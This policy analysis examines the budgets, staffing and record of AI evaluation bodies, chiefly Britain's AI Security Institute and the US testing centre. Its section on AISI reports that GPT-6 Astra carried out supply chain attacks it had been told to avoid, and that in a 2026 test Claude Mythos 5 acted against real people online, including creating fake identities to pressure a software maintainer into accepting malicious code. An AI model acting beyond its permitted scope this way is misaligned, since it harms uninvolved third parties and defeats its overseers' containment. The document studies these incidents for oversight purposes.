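These ratios give a total of $74 million to $79 million, $5 million to $10 million less than the Institute's figure. To reach $84 million with the same percentages, the centre would need about one support worker for every four technical staff. But the Institute says "up to" $84 million, and the gap is small compared with the other uncertainties.

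Pay is one of those uncertainties, since the Institute expects senior researchers and team leaders to need salaries above the top of the scale. If the average employee cost $500,000 instead of $350,000, the total would rise from $84 million to $120 million, assuming the same ratios. The total also leaves out some work that other agencies would pay for, since the Institute expects them to help develop tests involving chemical, biological and nuclear weapons.

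The estimate includes only about $5 million a year for computing. That would pay for roughly forty rounds of the sixty-combination test described in the previous section, which is reasonable for a dozen models but not if each one has to be tested on several such ranges. The estimate also doesn't list a secure building for the models. In *A National Center for Advanced AI Reliability and Security*, the Federation of American Scientists proposes a stronger version of CAISI with 80 to 150 technical staff. It would cost $67 million to $155 million a year to run and another $155 million to $275 million to set up.

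Some tests require the model's weights, the numbers that training produces, so the evaluator must hold a complete copy of a model that a hostile state would like to steal. The Federation therefore wants a facility cut off from outside networks, with defences strong enough to keep out a foreign intelligence service. The computing could be modest, at 128 to 512 advanced chips, compared with the 16,000 used to train one large model released in 2024. But secure facilities take a long time to build, and the Federation thinks a centre without one could not safely host models and would be severely limited in its evaluations.

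Running the centre at full strength for five years would cost $490 million to $1.05 billion on the Federation's figures, including the set-up, and $420 million on the Institute's. Both organisations are campaigning for a larger centre, so neither has much reason to look for savings. But the Institute calls its staffing estimate conservative and thinks the centre could hire far more people to study backdoors, hidden flaws that let an outsider control a model.

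### The assumption that tests last

Test development is the largest of the four budget lines, at 47% of the $52 million. The Institute expects the centre to do most of this work early. It argues that the tests, once built, "can run for many years before needing major updates", and that the engineers can then move to other work, such as running the tests.

This is too optimistic for tests of dangerous capabilities, as what happened to Zero Energy suggests. The Institute could not have known about that range, but a model had beaten The Last Ones only a month before the Institute published. Other parts of the line should last longer. A standard for securing a government data centre does not saturate, and a test for propaganda in Chinese models need not become easier as those models improve. Work on backdoors may also continue for years, because the Institute describes detecting them as an open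 research problem. The engineers doing that work would not be free to move either.

The Institute gives no multi-year budget, so the table below extends its figures over five years at constant prices, using invented growth rates. Test development accounts for about $40 million of the $84 million, including its share of support staff, overheads, contracts and computing.

| Assumption about developing tests | Cost in year 1 | Cost in year 5 | Five-year total |
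|---|---|---|---|
| Ends after two years | $84 million | $44 million | $301 million |
| Recurs every year at the same cost | $84 million | $84 million | $420 million |
| Recurs and costs 20% more each year | $84 million | $127 million | $517 million |
| Recurs and costs twice as much each year | $84 million | $680 million | $1,453 million |

If test development recurs at a constant cost, the annual cost stays at the $84 million the Institute asks for. But the 70 or so engineers never become available for other work, so the centre loses $119 million worth of work that the Institute expected from them in the last three years. Hiring others to do that work would bring the five-year total to $539 million. If only half of the spending on test development recurs after the second year, the total is about $360 million.

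The last row uses the doubling from the first section's example to show how quickly a fixed budget could become irrelevant. Even at 20% growth, a budget fixed at $84 million would be $8 million short in the second year. The Institute repeated its figure in *Preparing for Automated AI R&D* as a minimum, which would allow for growth. But a legislature that treats $84 million as the full cost will underfund the centre unless test development becomes much more productive.

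### Matching Britain's share

The Institute also claims that the United States would spend $850 million a year on CAISI if it devoted the same share of its government budget to evaluation as Britain does. American federal spending is roughly $7 trillion a year and British public spending roughly £1.3 trillion, so £10 million spent on AISI is the same share of government spending as about $54 million in the United States. For the $850 million figure to be right, AISI would have to spend about £158 million a year.

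The Federation of American Scientists puts AISI's initial funding at £100 million. If AISI spent all of that in one year, the same share of US federal spending would be about $540 million. Including state and local governments brings total American spending to roughly $11 trillion and the equivalent to about $850 million. This is arguably the fairer comparison, because the British total includes schools and policing, which American states and cities mostly pay for. However, AISI would have to spend £100 million every year for either figure to represent an annual budget, and the £100 million is only its initial funding.

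A country's share of spending shows how much priority it gives to evaluation, not how much evaluation it needs. Zero Energy would have cost about the same to build for a country of five million people as for one of 300 million, since both would test the same models. A large country therefore pays less per taxpayer, and a small one has good reason to share the cost with its neighbours.

### Staffing in other industries

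Stein, Gandhi and colleagues (2024), in *Public vs Private Bodies*, studied nine oversight regimes outside AI, eight American and one European, in fields such as aviation, medical software, company accounts and the cybersecurity of nuclear plants. They rated each as high, medium or low on seven factors, using public data as proxies. For example, they used the length of an industry's technical standards and the share still in draft to judge how uncertain its risks were, and salaries for similar jobs to judge how rare its auditors' skills were.

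Stein and colleagues group four of the factors under the term "criticality": the potential harm to outsiders, the uncertainty of the risks, the cost of checking a company's claims and the sensitivity of the information. Public bodies tended to do more of the auditing in fields where criticality was high and a few companies dominated the market, such as aviation and nuclear cybersecurity. Private auditors handled most audits of radio devices and company accounts.

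To estimate staffing for AI, Stein and colleagues divided the number of public employees doing audit work in each American industry by the industry's revenue. They then multiplied each ratio by $25 billion, their figure for the American generative AI industry in 2024. The last column below multiplies the resulting staff numbers by the Institute for Progress's figure of $350,000 per employee.

| Industry | Actual audit staff | Staff scaled to the AI industry | Yearly cost of scaled staff |
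|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear cybersecurity | 40 | 1,250–2,000 | $438–700 million |
| Aviation | 1,800 | 600–900 | $210–315 million |
| Power-grid cybersecurity | Under 30 | 250–400 | $88–140 million |
| Medical devices | 1,200 | 100–200 | $35–70 million |
| Credit ratings, radio devices and company accounts | 30 or fewer each | Under 30 each | Under $11 million each |

Stein and colleagues conclude that a jurisdiction as large as the United States or the European Union may need hundreds of audit staff if AI remains critical and concentrated in a few companies. The Institute's 149 staff would be about right if AI resembled medical devices, but far too few if it resembled aviation.

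The scaling is fragile, however. In the nuclear row, about 40 employees become well over a thousand because Stein and colleagues divide them by the small American market for cybersecurity at nuclear plants, which they put at $0.36 billion, rather than by the revenue of the nuclear industry. They also give a rate of about 67 staff per billion dollars, although the 36 employees they count would give 100. For aviation, they had to assume that the regulator divides its staff evenly between several duties.

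Stein and colleagues describe the estimate as a first, simplistic attempt and accept that an industry's size need not match its demand for audits. This limitation matters more as the AI industry grows. At revenues of $100 billion, the aviation comparison would imply a staff of 2,400 to 3,600. But a model whose customers double in number does not need twice as many evaluators, so the number of frontier models and of serious dangers would be a better guide to staffing.

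As a check on the first estimate, Stein and colleagues asked specialists how many people an audit of a single model would take, and eleven replied. Three worked at AI developers, three for regulators, three at non-profits and two at universities. The survey looked one to three years ahead and assumed high criticality. Four kinds of work would then each occupy 10 to 100 people for a month:

- specialists trying to get dangerous help from the model
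- elicitation, using elaborate tools or access to the model's internal workings
- studies of how people use the model
- studies of its wider effects on society

Judging the evidence would take another 3 to 20 people for a month, and managing the project would take 2 to 5. That adds up to 45 to 425 months of work per model, or $1.3 million to $12.4 million at $350,000 per employee per year. A centre testing ten such models a year would need 38 to 354 people. Adding all the low figures together and all the high ones together exaggerates the range somewhat, but the specialists stressed how uncertain their answers were.

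Neither estimate covers developing tests, which is the Institute's largest budget line and the one most likely to grow. Both are therefore better read as the cost of running and judging audits with tests someone else has already paid for.

### Dividing the work between public and private bodies

A government can spend less by leaving some evaluation to private firms. Stein and colleagues suggest that it first ask how critical an audit is. A critical audit needs an independent auditor, which may be a public body or a specialist that the public body appoints. For less critical audits, efficiency matters more, so the government should ask who already has the staff, skills and access, or could acquire them cheaply.

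On this basis they propose that public bodies take part directly in evaluations that concern national security, use sensitive information or need more than ordinary access to the model. These evaluations include white-box tests, which examine the model's internal workings, and grey-box tests, which use partial access. Private firms could audit a company's governance and most of its security under public supervision. They could also run routine black-box benchmarks, in which the tester sees only the model's inputs and outputs. The Institute's estimate divides the work similarly, leaving most tests of general ability to industry.

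Stein and colleagues recorded who does the auditing in each industry but did not measure how well it works, so their comparison cannot show that aviation's arrangements are worth copying. Private evaluation of AI also remains closely tied to the developers. The Federation of American Scientists overstates the problem in *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) when it says that safety claims "rely entirely" on tests by the companies or by evaluators they choose, since AISI and CAISI test models too. Even so, a government that wants independent private evaluators will probably have to pay for some of them, and for the staff who check their work.

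### The cost of keeping skills current

Staff also have to retrain as AI changes, which takes hours they could spend testing. Some then take their new skills to industry, leaving their posts empty while the centre recruits. The centre also loses whatever they knew but did not write down. Moving engineers from building tests to running them, as the Institute proposes, would take some retraining too.

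Mahmood (2026), in *Building AI Readiness in the U.S. Government*, blames the government's failure to compete with industry on pay caps, slow hiring and rules that force recruits to sell investments. The rules on investments may matter more than salary to a researcher with shares in an AI company. Britain's National Audit Office has found for many years that departments have incomplete workforce data and model their future needs poorly. It also lists high turnover and a lack of time to record lessons among the main barriers to learning in government.

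Suppose a centre has 150 technical posts at $350,000 each. All the rates that follow are invented. In a year of slow change, staff spend 10% of their time learning and 20% of them leave; in a year of fast change, those figures rise to 20% and 30%. Each vacancy lasts six months, new recruits work at half speed for their first six months, and colleagues spend two months recovering what each leaver knew.

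| Years of work | Slow change | Fast change |
|---|---|---|
| Posts | 150 | 150 |
| Lost to vacancies | 15 | 22.5 |
| Lost to learning | 13.5 | 25.5 |
| Lost while recruits settle in | 7.5 | 11.3 |
| Lost to recovering knowledge | 5 | 7.5 |
| Left for evaluation | 109 | 83.3 |
| Cost per year of evaluation work | $433,000 | $536,000 |

The centre loses 27% of its capacity in the slow year and 45% in the fast one, even if it saves the full cost of every empty post. For the growth condition, this means that evaluation per dollar falls by about a fifth from the slow year to the fast one, so the centre's tools would have to become nearly a quarter more productive just to make up the loss. The loss would also come during fast change, when the centre most needs new tests.

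Some of the loss depends more on rules than on money. Shortening vacancies from six months to three would give the centre nine more person-years of evaluation work in the fast year. Mahmood proposes a special hiring authority for AI experts and a part-time reserve of technologists. Stein and colleagues suggest keeping a pool of accredited outside experts under agreements that speed up their appointment, but warn that many publicly appointed auditors have conflicts of interest because they also work as consultants. *A National AI Laboratory to Support the Administration's AI Agenda*, another proposal from the Federation of American Scientists, proposes a federally funded research centre alongside CAISI that would recruit more easily.

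Higher pay could also offset part of its own cost by reducing staff turnover. If it cut departures in the fast year from 30% to 20%, the centre could spend about $29,000 more on each employee without raising the cost of a year's evaluation work. Whether that would persuade enough people to stay depends on what AI companies offer.

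## The UK AI Security Institute

Britain has been competing with AI companies for staff since 2023, and it has put more public money into evaluation than any other country for which figures are readily available. Stan (2026) reports in *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* that Bloomberg describes AISI as the world's best-funded government-backed AI body. If spending can keep a public evaluator ahead of frontier models, it is most likely to do so at AISI.

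AISI grew out of a taskforce that the government set up in 2023 with £100 million. Ministers turned it into an institute that November, when Britain hosted the first international summit on AI safety, and placed it inside the science department, DSIT. In July 2026 they announced that it would move to the Office for the Prime Minister and Cabinet, according to Computer Weekly. The move gives AISI a very direct connection to the officials who make decisions, which Whittlestone and Clark had warned a measurement body might lack.

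### Money, staff and pay

In its accounts for 2025–26, DSIT lists £240 million for AISI among its research allocations for the four years to March 2030. That averages £60 million a year, or about 0.4% of the department's research budget. ARIA, a government agency that funds high-risk research, gets five times as much.

The October 2026 Budget added £120 million for AISI. *We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026) puts the Budget money for AI at £500 million, but that package also pays for AI-powered cyber defences and for protecting schools, hospitals and councils. This other spending does not add to the country's evaluation capacity.

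These sums help settle whether matching Britain's share of public spending would cost the United States $850 million a year, as the Institute for Progress claimed (see the previous section). The table uses the same rough totals for public spending as that section and shows how much the answer depends on the period over which AISI spends the new money.

| AISI's funding | Per year | Same share of US federal spending | Same share of all US public spending |
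|---|---|---|---|
| £240 million over four years | £60 million | $323 million | $508 million |
| Another £120 million over the same four years | £90 million | $485 million | $762 million |
| The £120 million spent within two years | £120 million in those years | $646 million | $1,015 million |

The figure that the Institute for Progress gave in May 2026 was too high at the time on either measure. The Budget has since made it roughly right, at least if state and local spending counts.

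The 50% increase the Chancellor announced is large for a public body, but costs that grow quickly would soon absorb it. In the first section's invented example, the cost of adequate evaluation doubled every year. At that rate, the increase would cover about seventeen months of growth if AISI's productivity rose by half each year, and about seven months if productivity didn't rise. After that, a flat budget would fall behind again.

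AISI spends much of its money on people, and it adds a technical allowance to the ordinary civil service salary so that it can pay researchers more. Its job adverts in 2025 offered researchers total pay of £65,000 to £145,000, with the allowance making up more than half at the top of the range. At $1.30 to the pound, £145,000 is slightly less than the top of the American federal scale, which the Institute for Progress thought too low for senior researchers. AI companies can pay far more and also offer shares.

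AISI has to attract people with something other than salary. It says it is designed like a start-up inside government, and it also funds outside research, with more than £15 million in grants. Its staff work on models the public has not yet seen and can take their findings to ministers, which few employers can offer. AISI would probably find it harder to keep its researchers if it lost that access.

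### What AISI has found

DSIT reports that AISI had tested more than 30 of the most advanced models by 2026. That is roughly one a month since it began. AISI also publishes Inspect, free software for running evaluations, so other evaluators don't have to build their own.

AISI's most useful published work may be its measurement of trends. In its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, as the news site DIGIT summarises it, AISI compared models over about two years:

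- In 2023 models completed under 9% of hacking tasks at the level of an apprentice. In 2025 they completed about half.
- In 2025 a model for the first time completed an expert hacking task, of a kind that can require ten years of experience.
- Success on software tasks that take a person an hour rose from below 5% to more than 40%.
- Models also helped people without scientific training succeed at laboratory work that would previously have been beyond them.

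This is close to the repeated measurement that Whittlestone and Clark asked for. A single score of 50% would have given ministers little basis for predicting how soon to expect 90%.

The AI Security Institute compared the hacking skills of open models, which anyone can download, with those of closed models, which stay on the developer's computers. It found that two recent Chinese open models performed about as well as closed models released four to seven months earlier. Through most of 2025, the gap had been six to ten months. Developers can withdraw a closed model or tighten its safeguards, but nobody can recall an open model after its release. If the gap stays the same, a government that learns of a dangerous ability in a closed model has about half a year to prepare before an open model makes that ability available to everyone.

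AISI also tests how models behave, which is harder than testing what they can do. In September 2026 it reported that GPT-6 Astra had carried out supply chain attacks, which tamper with software that other people rely on. Judged on ability alone, the attacks would have counted as a success, but the software was outside the scope of the test. Markovic (2026) reports in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* that the model had instructions to leave such targets alone.

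AISI's testing has led developers to change their products mainly when it found weaknesses in their safeguards. In September 2025 OpenAI said that AISI had sent it more than a dozen reports of weaknesses in its protections against biological misuse. OpenAI responded with engineering fixes, changes to how it enforced its policies, and further training for the filters that catch dangerous requests. Anthropic reported the same month that one attack found by government testers had led it to restructure part of its safeguards.

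Both accounts come from companies that benefit from looking responsive, but the repairs are specific enough to believe. They also fit the companies' incentives, since a developer can fix a flaw without giving up sales. Neither company described delaying a release because of AISI's results. Outsiders cannot tell how AISI's private advice has affected decisions, so the published record may understate its influence.

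### The testing incident of 2026

On 28 July 2026, AISI's security team saw data leaving a testing system through Tor, a network that hides the source of internet traffic. The team reviewed 122 runs of one hacking challenge and found that in 10 of them an AI agent had acted against real people or organisations on the live internet. AISI counted 19 such actions, according to Bot Mutiny's *Claude Mythos 5 Fake Identities in UK AISI Test* (2026). Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 took 17 of them and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took two. In one run, Mythos 5 created fake identities to pressure the maintainer of a real software project into approving malicious code. The project did not accept the code, and AISI has found no evidence that any of the actions caused harm.

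AISI accepted some of the blame. It had given the agents internet access because real attackers have it, and had switched off the developers' filters against hacking. Both choices make sense for an evaluator that wants to see the most a model can do, but together they left little to stop a capable agent from acting outside the exercise.

AISI paused its highest-risk hacking evaluations and promised to tighten control of internet access, monitor tests as they ran and reconsider how it designed them. On 1 October it announced that it had made these changes, with help from the National Cyber Security Centre, and could resume most of its evaluation work. AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) adds that several of the institute's teams worked on the changes and that more remains to be done. It also describes the incident at AISI as one of several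 across the sector, so leaving the tests to private evaluators would not remove the problem.

The pause lasted about two months. If 30 of AISI's technical staff spent all of that time on security, AISI would have lost five person-years of work. That is about 5% of what a hundred people do in a year, worth perhaps £3 million of AISI's £60 million. The number 30 is a guess, but AISI could bear even twice that loss.

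The lost time was probably more serious. AISI had estimated in February that the length of the hacking tasks models can complete doubles every 4.7 months, which means it grows by about a third in two months. OpenAI also released GPT-6 Astra, a much stronger model, during the pause, when AISI could not run its riskiest hacking tests. AISI could still run less dangerous tests, and it published its results on Astra's supply chain attacks in September.

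Some of the cost will also recur. People or software must now watch the agents while they work, and a more capable agent needs stronger containment, so this cost rises with capability. Tighter controls can also make a test less realistic. An agent with restricted internet access has fewer tools than a criminal would give it, so AISI may underestimate what the model could do. AISI could simulate more of the internet inside the test, but someone has to build and maintain the simulation.

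AISI did get some useful evidence from the episode. It reported in October that when it replayed the scenario, telling Mythos 5 that the target was a real and unrelated person did not make the model attack less often. This weakens the reassuring explanation that the model attacked because it treated the scenario as a game. An evaluator that had kept its agents in a sealed system might not have thought to test this.

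### Access without legal power

AISI cannot make a developer hand over a model. In a parliamentary exchange, a minister attributed AISI's early access to developers' respect for it (Westminster Brief, *Artificial Intelligence*). In October 2025 a member of the House of Lords asked whether the government planned to give AISI binding regulatory functions. Baroness Lloyd of Effra replied for the government by describing AISI's research into serious risks (Parallel Parliament, *AI Security Institute*, 2025).

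This arrangement has advantages. A developer may show a research partner things it would hide from a regulator that could punish it, and AISI can change what it asks for without waiting for Parliament. DSIT reported in July 2026 that AISI had secured access agreements with the major frontier developers, but the weakness of those agreements became clear less than two months later.

*Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body* (Kelly, 2026) reported that Anthropic kept its new Mythos 5.1 model from AISI in early September, the first time it had excluded AISI from pre-release testing. Anthropic had limited the model to a set of American organisations and was working with the US government to widen access. On 22 September, Anthropic launched Claude Opus 5.5, and OpenAI launched GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. Three days later, *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold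 new AI models* (Kelly, 2026), citing Politico, reported that AISI would not get these models either.

Politico learned that the White House's Office of the National Cyber Director had asked both companies to withhold new models from AISI until American officials had tested them. Stan reports that a senior official said the government wanted to secure American systems before partners received the models, and explained, "Because they're American companies." A British official confirmed the story to Bloomberg.

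The threat did not last long. On 11 October the Telegraph reported that the Trump administration had reversed the request, according to The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026). By 1 December, AISI had published its tests of the two OpenAI models that beat Zero Energy, its hardest simulated network (Kovacs, *UK's Hardest AI Hacking Test Doesn't Survive Its First Round*, 2026). AISI tested them with their safeguards off, which an ordinary customer could not have done, so at least one developer was cooperating closely.

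Even a short interruption can matter a great deal if a decision is made during it. When a developer sells a model to the public, AISI can still buy access and test it, but only after the release decision and with the safeguards on. AISI could not buy access to Mythos 5.1, because only American organisations had the model. More money or staff would not have solved either problem.

A legal power to obtain models would help against a developer that simply preferred not to cooperate. Parliament could make testing a condition of selling a frontier model in Britain. But a company could respond by leaving the British market, and it would struggle to obey a British law if its own government forbade the transfer. Such a ban is a real possibility. Earlier in 2026 the US government had stopped Anthropic from releasing its latest models to any foreign national, Stan reports, citing Bloomberg. Access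 therefore depends partly on diplomacy for a country that does not host the leading developers.

Britain has some leverage in that diplomacy because AISI finds weaknesses in American models, which is useful to Washington as well as to London, and its tests would be expensive to duplicate. Nobody has shown that AISI's usefulness caused the reversal in October, but a weak institute would have given the White House less reason for it.

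### The letter to the Prime Minister

On 29 November 2026, AISI's two directors, de Zoete and Burnikell, wrote to the Prime Minister, Andy Burnham, about the growing risks from AI. AISI published their *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* (2026) the next day, at his request. The directors believed, but were "highly uncertain", that AI could outpace human oversight and control unless its course changed, and that serious harm might follow.

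They were most concerned about AI companies using AI to build their next models. According to The Straits Times, they wrote that the prospect of AI improving itself without human involvement "has come a lot closer in recent months". AISI's doubts about current safety methods, mentioned in the first section, come from the same letter.

The directors' hedging matters as much as their warning. They wrote that capabilities "could" outrun control, and that they were very unsure even of that. They may have meant a one-in-ten chance or a better-than-even one, which would justify quite different policies. The warning also covers more than evaluation, since a government might know exactly how dangerous a system was and still be unable to control it.

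AISI has an interest in warning of a growing danger because such warnings help justify its budget. But Burnham also spoke to the heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind the day before the letter, and the Prime Minister's Office attributes his concern about AI that develops with little or no human involvement to both conversations.

AISI is the best-funded evaluator in the world and has had three years, yet its directors now doubt that oversight will keep up. A critic of public investment could reasonably ask why a larger AISI would do better. That argument has some force against anyone who promised that an institute of this size would be enough, but it is weak evidence against further spending. The £120 million from the October Budget had had only a month to take effect, which is less time than it takes to hire a researcher. Nor does anyone know how badly informed ministers would have been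 without AISI. The letter itself is a product of the investment, because a prime minister with no such institute would have had to ask the companies.

Advocates of more spending can make the opposite mistake and treat every failure to keep up as proof of too little money, in which case no result could count against investment. It is fairer to ask what held AISI back in 2026 and whether more money would have fixed it.

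More money would have helped with the security failure by paying for a larger permanent security team. That team might have caught the problem in the design of the test, and would at least have left more researchers free to do their own work during the repairs. AISI could also have built several simulated networks of different difficulty at once, so that its results did not jump straight from failure to complete success. But AISI could not have used the money to obtain Mythos 5.1. Nor could it have bought a proven method for controlling systems more capable than today's, because no such method exists.

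AISI's workload is growing too. Burnham has asked it to publish details of new international standards for discussion before the next G20 meeting, in Miami, and he wants a G20 agreement on AI when Britain holds the presidency in 2027. He has also offered AISI's expertise to other countries and to AI companies. These tasks may be worthwhile, but the people best able to write a standard or advise a foreign government are often the people who design the tests. Unless AISI hires quickly, some of the Budget's £120 million will pay for this extra work instead of better evaluations.

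The record therefore supports more investment in AISI, but for narrower purposes than the warning might suggest. Spending on security staff and a wider range of tests should produce results within a year or two. Research on controlling more capable systems is also worth funding and may be the most valuable investment, but ministers should not count on it to produce a working test by any particular date.

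## The US centre for AI testing

In November 2023, the United States and Britain each announced a testing body called the AI Safety Institute. The United States put its institute in the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the part of the Commerce Department that develops technical standards. In June 2025 the Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and, according to the Institute for Progress, directed it more towards national security and foreign AI.

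Open Magazine's *Trump Announces ‘Super Intelligence Force’ to Coordinate US AI Policy* reports that in 2026 President Trump ordered the executive branch to say "Super Intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence". The centre's name changed again as a result. By October it had become CAISSI, and its newer documents use "SI" where older ones used "AI".

The centre has two jobs, according to NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*. It tests American and foreign systems for demonstrable risks, such as cyberattacks and help with biological or chemical weapons. It also represents American interests abroad, to "guard against burdensome and unnecessary regulation of American technologies by foreign governments". Defending American companies overseas gives the centre some reason to be lenient when it tests their products.

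### The budget

For fiscal 2026, which ended on 30 September, Congress gave the centre up to $10 million, with no minimum. The centre also had a $10 million loan for fiscal 2025 and 2026 together from the Technology Modernization Fund, which finances technology projects at federal agencies. The Institute for Progress counts half of the loan towards each year, so the centre had about $15 million in 2026.

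Regular funding has hardly grown. The centre's budget in March 2024 was also $10 million, according to the EA Crux Project's wiki page *US AI Safety Institute*. Apart from the loan, the centre could therefore meet the growth condition only by getting more evaluation out of each dollar.

The Institute for Progress's $84 million plan includes about 149 technical staff. At the same ratio of staff to funding, $15 million would pay for about 27 and $10 million for about 18. The loan period is now over, so the centre probably started fiscal 2027 with a third less money than the year before, unless the Commerce Department found other funds. In November, ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026) put the centre's allocation at $10 million a year, about an eighth of AISI's.

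The administration has asked Congress for $27 million for 2027, made up of a base of $11 million and another $16 million for rapid testing of frontier systems, evaluations of Chinese models and assessments of AI progress. The total is close to what the Institute for Progress thinks a limited centre would need. But officials prepared the request before Anthropic released Claude Mythos Preview, whose hacking ability surprised much of the government.

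Congress had not settled the matter by early December. The Senate Appropriations Committee (2026) released five funding bills for 2027 on 12 November. The *Explanatory Statement for Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies Appropriations Bill, 2027* recommends $81.06 billion for a group of agencies that includes NIST, and supports research at NIST in AI and several other fields. The centre's entire $27 million would be about 0.03% of that total, so affordability is hardly the obstacle.

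For now, the government is running on a continuing resolution, a stopgap law that generally holds agencies to the previous year's spending. It expires on 11 December. The Stand Up for Science Foundation's *Guardrails and Oversight in the Senate FY27 Appropriations Bills* warns that the 2027 sums and the wording meant to protect them are still unsettled. A budget of $27 million rather than $10 million would pay for about 30 more technical staff, but the centre can't sensibly offer those jobs until it knows which budget it will have.

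### What the centre has produced

The centre has done a good deal with this money. In 2026 it signed agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI for testing before and after release and for joint research, according to CDO Magazine's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation Expands Partnerships With Frontier AI Developers* (2026). The agreements build on earlier partnerships, which the parties renegotiated to fit Lutnick's directives. The new agreements are voluntary, so the centre depends on developers' goodwill, much as AISI does.

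The centre may have more leverage through government purchasing. NIST lists an agreement under which the centre supports evaluation when the General Services Administration, the government's purchasing agency, buys AI for federal use. A developer that wants to sell to the government has a commercial reason to cooperate.

The centre's evaluations of Chinese models are its most informative public work. It evaluated DeepSeek V4 Pro in April 2026, and in July it assessed GLM-5.2, an open model from the Chinese company Z.ai. NIST's *CAISI Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) reports that:

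- GLM-5.2 was probably the most capable open model at its release.
- Its overall ability was similar to that of OpenAI's GPT-5.2, released about six months earlier.
- In hacking it was similar to Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, released about four months earlier.
- Its safeguards allowed help with developing cyberattacks, and blocked fewer sensitive biology questions than those of the American models used for comparison.
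- It appeared harder to hijack or trick than other Chinese open models, though anyone who runs an open model on their own computers can get around its safeguards.

These gaps are close to AISI's estimate that open models trail closed ones by four to seven months. The agreement between the two public bodies is some reassurance that neither is badly wrong.

The centre compares models over time on a common scale, on which a 400-point lead multiplies the odds of solving a task by ten. If one model solves a task half the time, its odds are 1 to 1, and a model 400 points higher has odds of 10 to 1, or a 91% chance. On an easier task that the weaker model solves 90% of the time, the same 400 points raise the chance only to about 99%. A nearly saturated test would therefore hide most of the difference between the models, which a scale built from many tests helps to show.

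The centre finished its assessment 22 days after Z.ai released GLM-5.2 to the public, and the findings became public nine days later. This is quick for a small team, but it was too late to affect the release, which the centre had no power over anyway. The findings could still help American agencies decide whether to use the model and how to prepare for its misuse.

The centre also writes guidance for other evaluators. It published one draft in early 2026, described in NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*. It published another in November on measuring uplift, meaning how much more people can do with a model's help than without it. The public can comment on the November draft until 22 February 2027, according to NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026).

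In October the centre joined the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) in issuing ten voluntary practices for handling accidents with AI agents. NIST, NSA and CISA's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026) defines a "control incident" as one in which an agent takes significant actions that nobody told it to take and that break the limits its operator set. AISI's testing incident in July would fit this definition. The practices include notifying the government, sharing information with the public and strengthening containment before restarting the agents.

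The government was still surprised in April. The Institute for Progress reports that after Anthropic released Mythos Preview, the White House hurriedly set up a task force, and the Treasury and the Federal Reserve called bank chiefs to an impromptu meeting. CISA, which protects critical infrastructure, still had no access to the model weeks later. The Institute blames the centre's small budget. A larger budget would have paid for more forecasts and briefings, but CISA's lack of access was at least partly a failure of coordination.

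### Three heads in four months

In April 2026 the administration appointed Collin Burns, an AI researcher, to run the centre and removed him four days later. Representative Ro Khanna, a Democrat, wrote to Lutnick that many people attributed the removal to the administration's hostility towards Burns's former employer, but he did not present this explanation as established (Khanna, 2026). The next director, Chris Fall, resigned in July after three months. NIST's director, Arvind Raman, then became acting head (Bennet, 2026) and still held both jobs in November.

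A larger budget would not have kept Burns in post. It might not have attracted a good successor either, since a researcher leaving industry to run the centre has to consider how long the appointment will last. Senior staff are also harder to recruit when they don't know whom they will work for. ABC News reports that people have left the centre, but not how many or why.

### The halt to public reports

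In June 2026, administration officials told the centre to pause public reports on its reviews of AI models while they carried out a new executive order, according to a Wall Street Journal story cited in Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*. On 30 June, Senator Ted Budd, a Republican, asked the White House to let the centre publish its research where possible (Office of Senator Budd, 2026).

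The pause was partial. The centre published its assessment of GLM-5.2 in July and continued to issue guidance in the autumn, so ABC News's claim that the centre "has stopped publishing its research" is too broad. Khanna's narrower complaint in August, set out in House Select Committee on the CCP Democrats' *Khanna Raises Alarm Over Center for AI Standards and Innovation* (2026), was that the centre had stopped releasing findings about propaganda and censorship in Chinese models.

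An assessment of a Chinese model is weak evidence that the centre could publish unfavourable findings about an American one. The administration has also been secretive about its wider testing plans. In September it reached an agreement with the Protect Democracy Project, a non-profit that had sued for documents on the administration's voluntary testing framework. It then declined to produce key documents, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*.

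There are good reasons to withhold some results. A detailed account of how a model broke into a network could help criminals, and developers may share more with the centre if they trust it to keep their secrets. But these reasons only justify removing details from a report, and they don't apply well to findings about censorship.

How much secrecy matters depends on who has to decide. A private briefing may serve the White House as well as a public report when it is deciding whether to ask a company to delay a model. But Congress, state governments and hospitals also make decisions about AI, and they cannot use unpublished results. Outside researchers also cannot find mistakes in unpublished tests. Publishing a summary costs very little, so the halt in publication reduced the value of the centre's work without saving much money.

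### Closer to the White House

The centre began moving towards the White House before the dispute over its reports. In about April, Lutnick invited two White House officials to help manage it: Michael Kratsios, who directs science policy, and Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director. Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026), citing The Information, reports that in October the administration planned to move three of the centre's senior officials to the White House to work under Kratsios and Cairncross. A White House official said coordination problems with the Commerce Department had shown that the centre's leaders needed to be closer to decisions on AI.

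Two former officials told the Associated Press in November that the administration had asked the centre's officials to report informally to a White House office. The centre is still formally part of the Commerce Department, and it is not obvious who is accountable for it. Budd addressed his letter about publication to Cairncross and Kratsios, while Khanna addressed his to Lutnick.

Critics fear that the White House could alter or suppress findings to please AI companies. Caroline Siegel Singh of the Federation of American Scientists hopes instead for "nonpartisan or bipartisan technocratic experts". Supporters of the change think closeness to the president could bring the centre more prominence and perhaps more money.

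Both sides may be right. A measurement body needs a connection to decision-makers, and AISI has also moved closer to its head of government. But AISI did so formally and publicly, and it has kept publishing results that embarrass developers. The American centre came under White House influence through an invitation and an informal request, in the same year that officials restricted what it could publish.

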